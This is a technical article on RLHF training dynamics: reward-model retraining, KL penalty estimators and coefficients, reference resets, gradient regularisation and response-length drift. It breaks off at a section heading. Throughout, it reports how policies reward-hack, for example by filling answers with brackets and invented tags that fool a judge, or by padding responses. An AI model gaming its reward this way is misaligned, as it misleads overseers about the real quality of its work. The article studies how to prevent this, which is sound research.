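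| Policy and task | PPO or GRPO | With corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summarisation | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summarisation | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarisation | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summarisation (GRPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat responses | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat responses | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. The other rows come from single runs. The largest gain, on Pythia 2.8B, partly reflects a poor baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% on the same task. The chat gains are only about three points. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one gold model.

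The method added about 19% to the training time.

Continuing from the latest policy worked here, although it failed for Wolf and colleagues. It probably worked because these policies were in better condition when the reward model changed. Their first reward model was trained on about 278,000 comparisons, and the KL coefficient was at least 0.05.

#### How much of the gain comes from the new reward model?

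The method changes the reference policy, the critic and the optimiser as well as the reward model, so the researchers tested some of these changes separately. Each test was a single run with Pythia 1B on summarisation.

| Run | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the reference policy moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
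| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points, about two-thirds of the full method's 12.1-point gain. The remaining 4.2 points combine the effects of new reward models and resets. For the version with one retraining, the difference is only 1.1 points. Given the variation between seeds in the main experiment, a single run can't establish differences this small.

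A looser KL penalty alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers also tried different values of β in ordinary PPO, which improved the gold score but never matched the full method.

#### How close to 1 are the weights?

The researchers flatten the weights so that a few comparisons don't dominate. They first replace the denominator of the raw weight with a weighted average of the SFT model's probability for the pair (90%) and the current policy's (10%), which caps the ratio at 10. They then raise the ratio to the power of 0.001. The table shows the effect on pairs whose probability has changed by different amounts.

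| Change in the pair's log-probability | Raw weight | Weight used in training |
|---|---|---|
| −100 nats | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.905 |
| −10 nats | 0.00005 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| +10 nats | 22,026 | 1.0023 |
| +100 nats | 3 × 10⁴³ | 1.0023 |

At this setting, no comparison can have a weight above 1.0023. A pair that has become 22,000 times more probable gets only 1.2% more weight than one that has become 22,000 times less probable. Retraining therefore minimises almost the same loss as the original training.

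Taking the geometric mean of the token-level ratios in a 106-token response requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094. This is about nine times the exponent of 0.001 that the paper describes as roughly equivalent.

Tests of other exponents, without the cap, show no clear benefit from stronger weighting. The win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Even at 0.03, where the pair that had become more probable would count 82% more than the other, the win rate was no higher than at 0.001.

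The experiments lack a control with an exponent of zero, in which the reward model is retrained on the same comparisons without weighting. That model might do just as well as the weighted one. Two reward models trained on the same data usually make somewhat different errors, so switching to a new one could remove the reward for errors that the policy had learned to exploit. Without this control, the experiments support the procedure as a whole but provide little evidence that importance weighting itself helps.

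In theory, more frequent retraining should keep the weights closer to the current policy, but the final gold score was better with retraining every 100,000 rollouts than every 50,000 or 25,000. The researchers suggest that the critic, which they reset at each retraining, takes a long time to become accurate again.

#### Labels from the policy's own agreement

As a baseline, the same paper implements a method that labels the current policy's responses automatically. The method generates ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats responses from the largest group as better than the rest. On summarisation with Pythia 1B, the method's win rate averaged 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and varied widely between seeds.

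These labels are especially vulnerable to auto-induced shift. As the policy produces more of one type of answer, that type is more often the largest group, whether or not it is good.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also leaves the current policy's responses unlabelled, but uses them to change how the reward model represents text. In its method, DIAL, a language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. One output learns from the original comparisons to convert the embedding into a score. A second output learns to distinguish the embeddings of the labelled responses from those of the current policy's responses, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. If this succeeds, what the reward model learned about the old responses should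 carry over to the new ones.

DIAL measures the difference between the two sets using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other. Unlike an importance weight, it still works when the two sets don't overlap.

Wu and Choudhury tested continual adaptation on XSTest, a set of questions that may look harmful and that a model should either answer or refuse. After each epoch of PPO, they sampled responses from the policy and adapted the reward model to them. Averaged over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a frozen reward model, and the policy did better on held-out questions. The test is narrow because the reward depends only on whether the model correctly chose to answer or refuse.

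Wu and Choudhury also prove that the reward model's error on new responses is at most its error on the labelled ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of texts, where K limits how quickly the score can change. Training can't reduce that distance. DIAL instead reduces the distance between the embeddings of the two sets of responses. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model can do this by matching the wrong groups, so that the embeddings of bad new responses resemble those of good labelled ones.

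Making the two sets match can also remove real differences. In the three-response example, C makes up 10% of the SFT model's responses but 47% of the policy's responses after two updates. A network could make those two sets indistinguishable only by blurring the distinction between A, B and C, which the score depends on. Training on the original comparisons counteracts this, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two losses.

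DIAL's other experiments, which transfer a reward model between types of text, show that labels can still add a lot. On legal questions in Korean, a reward model trained on English comparisons had an accuracy of 60%. DIAL raised this to 68% with unlabelled Korean text, close to the 69% of a model trained on Korean labels. In the transfer from short fragments of student essays to full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on labelled full essays reached 0.86.

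## Why does the KL divergence grow, and how should the KL penalty respond?

Many teams freeze the reward model during a run and rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. The KL divergence still grows. The two policies are usually identical at the start of training, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and the penalty's gradient is also zero, however large its coefficient β is. The reward's gradient isn't zero, so the first updates move the policy away from the reference.

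After that, each further gain in reward requires more KL. In the three-response example, the first update adds 0.36 nats of KL per point of mean reward gained, the second 1.04 and the third 1.71. With a penalty, the KL should therefore level off where the reward and penalty gradients balance.

### Measuring KL from rollouts

The trainer can't go through every possible response, so it estimates the KL by averaging the log-ratios of the rollouts in the current batch. (Some implementations also cap these log-ratios, which causes the KL clipping error described earlier.)

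A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that the KL over whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level KLs. Longer responses therefore have a larger KL even if the policy has moved no further at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token response contributes 0.5 nats and a 200-token response contributes 2.

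Some dashboards show the average KL per token instead of the total per response. GRPO's objective, as written in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), averages both the reward term and the KL term over each response's tokens. This leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged within a response, but a logged KL of 0.01 nats per token in one run may be equivalent to 2 nats per response in another.

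A single log-ratio can be negative, although the true KL never is, so an average over a small batch is noisy. John Schulman proposed two alternatives that are now common. If ρ is the reference policy's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's, the three estimators are:

K1 = −log ρ

K2 = ½ (log ρ)²

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The table applies them to the three-response example after two updates, when the true KL is 0.57.

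| | Probability | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.176 | −1.22 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| B | 0.353 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.471 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.04 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

K1 and K3 both have the right average, because ρ averages 1 over the policy's own responses, so the extra terms in K3 cancel on average. K3 is less than half as noisy as K1, which makes it a good choice for a dashboard. That does not make it a good choice for the penalty, as explained below.

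### The best policy for each β

The first section gave the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective J:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To derive the formula, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Substituting this into J, for any policy π, gives

J = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

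The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL is zero. So the best policy is π*, and its J is β · log Z.

The second equation also shows that r(y) − β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this property generation consistency and builds a training loss from it. In the three-response example with β = 0.72, the common value is 0.72 · ln 3.4, or 0.88, the penalised score that A, B and C all had after two updates.

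The example used no penalty, but each update still produces one of these optimal policies. Before rescaling, n updates multiply each starting probability by 2^(n · r). This equals exp(n · r · ln 2), so the policy after n updates is the optimum for β = 1/(n · ln 2).

| Updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β for which this policy is best | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Mean reward | 0.88 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
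| KL from the start in nats | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 1.57 |

Along this path, the marginal gain in reward from additional KL falls from 1.44 points per nat after one update to 0.36 after four. A penalty with coefficient β stops the policy where this rate has dropped to β. In this idealised setting, stopping the unpenalised run at the right update would have the same effect.

The formula depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so if a different reward model halved all the scores, β = 0.72 would stop the policy where β = 1.44 does now. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) dealt with this by normalising the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the initial model's responses.

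The KL penalty controls how closely the policy follows the reward model, but no choice of β can correct a wrong score. When the reward model overrates C, as in the earlier version of the example, the best β on this path is about 0.56, which gives a gold reward of only 0.60, compared with 1 for a policy that always gives B.

In practice, trained policies also have a higher KL than their reward requires. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy for one task by sampling many continuations from the initial model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

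### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

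new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.03. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so the new β is 0.03 · 1.02 = 0.0306. At a KL of 6.6 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%. Since β can't change by more than 2% per step, doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

β keeps rising for as long as the KL is above the target, so it can end up too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control, starting from β = 0.05, whose reward began to drop midway. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. Adaptive control doesn't guarantee a reasonable KL either. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*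 (2024), the researchers used an adaptive coefficient but still had to discard runs that ended above a KL of 20, because in their experience such values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

How strict a KL target is also depends on response length. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats for 24-token continuations. A target of 10 nats allows an average of about 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens, but only 0.05 over 200. If responses get longer during a run, the measured KL rises and the controller increases β, even when the policy has moved no further at each token.

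### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO for RLHF traditionally subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward, then treats the result as an ordinary reward when computing the policy gradient. GRPO instead adds a KL estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly. Although both methods penalize KL divergence, they generally produce different gradients.

The KL depends on the policy's parameters in two ways: they determine which responses the policy samples, and they determine the log-ratio of each response. Automatic differentiation can't go back through the sampling, so a KL estimate in the loss captures only the second effect. Tang and Munos work out what this does to each estimator:

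- With K1, the gradient is ∇ log π_θ, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The penalty adds noise and doesn't restrain the policy at all.
- With K3, the gradient belongs to a KL with the two policies swapped, which averages over the reference policy's responses.
- With K2, the gradient is correct, even though K2 is the one biased estimate of the KL itself.

Swapping the policies in the KL divergence changes the optimum. With β = 0.72, the correct penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47, while the swapped penalty gives them 0.20, 0.19 and 0.60. The swapped penalty mostly penalises the policy for making the reference's common responses rare. This keeps A's probability from falling further, but leaves B with little more than half the probability it has under the correct penalty.

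A per-token penalty in the loss also doesn't penalize a token for leading into text where the two policies disagree strongly. Subtracting K1 from the reward does, because the full sum of log-ratios affects the gradient of every token.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these choices in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. The rewards were verifiable, but the penalty works the same way with a learned reward model.

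| Estimator and position | Gradient of the KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss should in theory behave like no penalty, but the Llama model became unstable at three of the four values of β tested, which is consistent with the penalty adding noise. Correct gradients also gave better final models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, was stable despite its bias, presumably because the swapped KL still pulls the policy towards the reference.

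K3 can also cause problems, because ρ becomes very large when the policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference does. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that K2 was much more stable than K3, which was unstable for a similar reason, in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right.

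All of this assumes that rollouts are sampled from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a batch comes from an earlier policy, GRPO's KL term also lacks the importance weight needed to correct for the change in policy.

### Training without a KL penalty

The KL penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones, and it requires running a second model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

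The case for removing the KL penalty is strongest with verifiable rewards, because there is no learned reward model whose accuracy depends on staying near the initial policy, and a model must move far from that policy to learn long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, argues that this reasoning mostly applies to base models that haven't had SFT. Its run started from a model that could already write coherent reasoning, and a small penalty improved stability and helped maintain entropy.

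An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much the reward matters. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

| Reward and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
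|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty slowed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, removing the penalty ruined the larger model. In the smaller model's unpenalised run, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and fell, and the responses filled with brackets and invented formatting tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. A learned reward model can make the same kind of error, which is a good reason not to carry over the no-penalty recipe from verifiable rewards to ordinary RLHF. The researchers didn't tune β here, so a weaker penalty might have slowed the smaller model less with the program.

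### Resetting the reference policy

A reference reset keeps the penalty but measures distance from a recent copy of the policy. At the reset, the measured KL and the penalty's gradient both drop to zero.

*Scaling Up RL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards for about 16,000 GPU-hours. As training went on, the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss, so that the policy barely changed. The team therefore did a reset whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, replacing the reference policy and clearing the optimiser's running averages.

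β was only 0.0001, so it may seem odd that the KL term could dominate anything. One possible reason is that the penalty used K3. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a 10,000th of the reference's probability, K3 is about 9,990, and even this tiny β turns it into a penalty of 1. Such tokens are rare by definition, but one of them can produce a large gradient.

The first run ended with instability and falling validation scores. After a reset, with the settings otherwise unchanged, the scores rose again. That's encouraging, but clearing the optimiser may have contributed to the recovery. Later resets came with other changes, such as new data, more rollouts per prompt and a longer response limit, so they are even weaker evidence for the effect of resets alone.

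#### Resets and a weaker penalty

If the KL term's dominance were the whole problem, a smaller β should solve it just as well. The optimum formula shows why. Suppose each stage of training reaches its best policy before the next reset. The first stage ends at

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

After i stages the exponent is i · r/β, so the policy is the optimum for a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. In the three-response example, a stage with β = 1.44 has the same effect as one update. Two such stages produce the same policy as a single stage with β = 0.72.

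Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets have any effect beyond this. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the preference data and judged the results, while the reward model used for training stayed frozen. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for runs with and without resets. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries.

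| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B, which was already the best. This agrees with the earlier test of reward-model correction, where moving the reference accounted for most of the gain.

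Weakening the penalty did not reproduce the improvement from resets. For Pythia 1B, no constant β matched resets. Lowering β to β/i at each stage i while keeping the original reference did clearly better than a constant β, but still worse than resets. At step 1,200, a run with resets and β = 0.3 had a similar proxy reward to one with β = 0.06 and no resets, roughly as the formula predicts, but its gold reward was much higher.

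So the two routes apparently lead to different policies with similar proxy rewards. The formula can't explain this because it describes only where each stage would end if training were perfect, not how the policy gets there. Ackermann and colleagues also put the KL penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate from TRL, a popular training library that Tang and Munos list among the implementations with an incorrect KL gradient. Correcting the gradient might remove some of the gap between ordinary GRPO and GRPO with resets.

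#### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the reward around the policy. When a policy exploits an error in the reward model, they argue, it often sits on a sharp peak, where small changes to the parameters would lower the proxy reward a lot. On a flat peak, small changes hardly matter. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training that keeps the gradient small tends to find flat peaks.
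2. On a flat peak, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a large difference in their proxy scores must be an error. With fewer such pairs, the reward model makes fewer of these errors on the policy's own responses.

They put a number on the third step. Call a pair of responses sharp if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K. If the true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, and K is greater than Lδ, the reward model's extra preference loss (compared with the true reward's) is at least

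2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the logistic function and P is the share of sharp pairs among the policy's responses. With K = 3, Lδ = 1 and P = 10%, sharp pairs alone add at least 0.01 to the loss.

Measurements from a Pythia 1B run fit this explanation. After each reset, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) spiked while the reward rose quickly. It fell once the reward levelled off. Sharpness, measured by randomly perturbing the parameters 32 times, fell with it, as did the frozen reward model's loss on the policy's responses. The next stage therefore began in a region where the reward model was more accurate, which is why the paper recommends training well past the point where the reward stops rising. More steps between resets generally gave better results, but took far more computation.

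The theory's setting differs substantially from that of language models. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models sample discrete tokens. The proof also needs a measure of distance between responses, and there is no obvious one. In mathematics, changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward may not change gradually. The formula gives only a lower bound on the error from sharp pairs, so removing those pairs doesn't limit other kinds of error.

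The overrated response C shows the last problem. Between the second and fourth updates, the gradient norm on the three logits falls from 0.42 to 0.21, because C is taking over and there is less left to change. Over the same updates, the reward model's ranking accuracy falls from 47% to 13%. The policy is approaching a flat maximum at the wrong response. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could encourage reward hacking in such a case, though they didn't see it happen.

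### Penalising the gradient instead

If flatness is what makes resets work, a team could aim for it directly. Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared gradient norm:

E[ r(x, y) ] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

In this formula, J is the mean proxy reward without a KL term, and γ sets the penalty's strength. To estimate the penalty's gradient, the trainer computes the ordinary gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same rollouts, and compares the two. In one mathematics experiment, this procedure lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

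Ackermann and colleagues compared the options on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models and a learned reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences and judged the final responses against reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL with no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
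| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than the plain KL penalty at 3B and made almost no difference at the smaller sizes. Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but its lead was large only at 3B, and that result comes from a single pipeline.

The researchers ran the entire process for the 1.5B model three times, starting from SFT, to see how much the results varied. The KL penalty reached 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, resets reached 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, and gradient regularisation reached 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. The starting models and reward models mattered much more than the choice of method. Gradient regularisation did best in the two runs with weaker reward models, and resets did best in the run with the strongest.

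With the language-model judge, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% accuracy on GSM8K for the 0.5B model and 67.8% for the 1.5B model, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. In the unpenalised run, the gradient norm rose just as the policy began to fool the judge. Training with regularisation and a 1.5B judge gave about the same accuracy as training with a 4B judge and no regularisation, and took slightly less total time.

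Gradient regularisation helped even when a program checked the answers, raising accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller model and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger. On a harder mathematics dataset, unpenalised training's accuracy on the hardest problems began to fall after 250 steps, dropping from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000, while with gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

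However, one result in the paper's appendix makes it hard to conclude that gradient regularisation can always replace the KL penalty. In a test of implementation choices on the summarisation task, with one run per setting, the best gradient-regularised Pythia 1B model had a win rate of 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. These runs may have been shorter.

### Can resets let the policy drift too far?

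The obvious objection to resets is that they remove the limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. After i stages the effective coefficient is β/i, which approaches zero as i grows, so the penalty slows the policy's movement without stopping it.

Teams usually log the KL from the current stage's reference, which can understate the total drift. In the three-response example, four stages with β = 1.44 end 0.14, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06 nats from their own references, but the final policy is 1.57 nats from the original, more than three times their sum. To measure the total drift, a team also has to keep the original model and compute the KL from it.

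Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that the policy's distance from the initial model matters less than how much gold reward it gains at that distance. When they plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model, resets outperformed every constant β they tried on Pythia 1B. A team can also limit drift by limiting the number of resets, since five stages at β = 0.3 have the same theoretical optimum as a single stage at 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues also describe an alternative called Elastic Reset, which keeps a connection to the original model by maintaining a moving average of the policy's weights, periodically replacing the policy with that average, and restarting the average from the initial model.

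The reply is convincing for summarisation runs of about 1,500 steps that can be checked with a gold reward model. It's weaker for qualities that the gold reward doesn't measure. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write in a positive style, they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a run like that, a reset would loosen the only part of the objective that protected coherence and relevance, and both could get worse without lowering the proxy reward or a gold reward for style.

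## Why does response length drift?

Longer responses can account for part of the growth in KL. In the three-response example, the mean length rose because C, the best-scoring response, was also the longest.

A training curve for length would look the same if C were a better answer, if the reward model overrated long answers, or if the loss penalised long failures too weakly. The cause matters because shortening responses would do harm if C were better.

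### Reward models that score longer answers higher

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 responses from an SFT model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Longer responses tended to get higher scores. A reward model can learn length as a shortcut if labellers tend to prefer longer answers, or if good answers are often longer.

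*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured length bias in three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). The labels mildly favoured length, with the longer response winning 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But when reward models trained on these datasets scored eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

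Their explanation is that the reward models learned little from most comparisons. For most pairs, the difference between the two responses' scores stayed near zero throughout training. The longer response had won in most of the pairs that a model predicted confidently and correctly, and the shorter response had won in most of the pairs that it predicted confidently but incorrectly.

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO.

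| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| PPO's win rate against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the share in the third row, they sorted responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped, so few bands contained many responses from both. They therefore repeated the measurement with three times the KL coefficient, which kept the policy closer to the SFT model. The shares became 15%, 57% and 19%, so the original 2% for WebGPT is probably too low, but length still accounts for most of the gain there.

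A low share doesn't show that the longer answers are worse. In the three-response example, each length has only one response, so the share is zero even in the version where C really is the best answer.

A more direct test replaces the reward model with a length-only reward, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. By this test, the learned reward models were hardly better than the length-only reward. However, the win rates came from language models simulating human judges, and these models may also favour longer answers.

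Length can't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, a policy rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

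#### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues also tried to keep responses short. The table gives the mean length in tokens and, in brackets, the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means they reported no usable result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
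| Rewards normalised | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty added to reward | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Long responses left out | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Comparisons balanced by length | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched answers added as losers | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

Penalising length or leaving out long responses often stopped the reward from rising, which suggests that the policy was improving little besides length. The changes to PPO usually slowed the growth in length, but in every run that worked, the responses were still longer than the SFT model's.

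To balance the comparisons, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this removed nearly all of the correlation between the reward model's scores and length. The policy's responses were shorter than the SFT model's (148 tokens versus 203), and judges preferred them to standard PPO's. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing therefore seems to work only when the remaining comparisons contain something other than length that the reward model can learn.

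Shen and colleagues keep all the comparisons and train a main network and a much smaller one on them together. The smaller network has a higher learning rate and receives noisy inputs, so it should learn only crude patterns such as length. PPO then uses only the main network, whose scores depend less on length than those of an ordinary reward model.

### How the loss weights long responses

Length can also drift because of how the trainer averages the loss. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Standard GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens and then over the responses, which is called sequence-level averaging. *DAPO* instead uses token-level averaging, a single average over all the tokens in the group. *ARLArena* (2026) describes these as the two most common choices, and Verma points out that they differ by one line of code.

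Suppose a group contains two correct responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, and two failed responses of the same lengths. The advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each failed one. The table shows the weight each rule gives to a token and to the whole response.

| Response | Token, sequence-level | Response, sequence-level | Token, token-level | Response, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
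| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.25 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.000625 | +0.25 | +0.001 | +0.4 |
| Failed, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| Failed, 400 tokens | −0.000625 | −0.25 | −0.001 | −0.4 |

With sequence-level averaging, each token in a 400-token incorrect response gets a quarter of the penalty that a token in a 100-token one gets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. The policy gradient doesn't divide by response length, because the advantage multiplies the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Their method, Dr. GRPO, therefore divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

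Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, so it may also affect runs with learned reward models. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where all sequences have the same length and the division is harmless.

#### Which way does the bias push?

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training problems lengthen responses because more of the rollouts fail. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that high accuracy should shorten them, though it describes the effect as fairly small in ordinary GRPO. But the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero at any accuracy. If correct and incorrect responses had the same distribution of lengths, the average advantage at every length would be zero, and the pressures toward longer and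 shorter responses would cancel in the first expected update.

The balance can shift toward shorter responses. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips whole responses instead of single tokens, so it discards many more tokens. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, correct responses then dominate the gradient, and responses get steadily shorter. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports a similar problem in a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter rollouts were more likely to have positive advantages, so sequence-level averaging pushed the model to list fewer objects. Dividing by a constant instead of by response length removes this source of bias.

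#### Evidence that failures get longer

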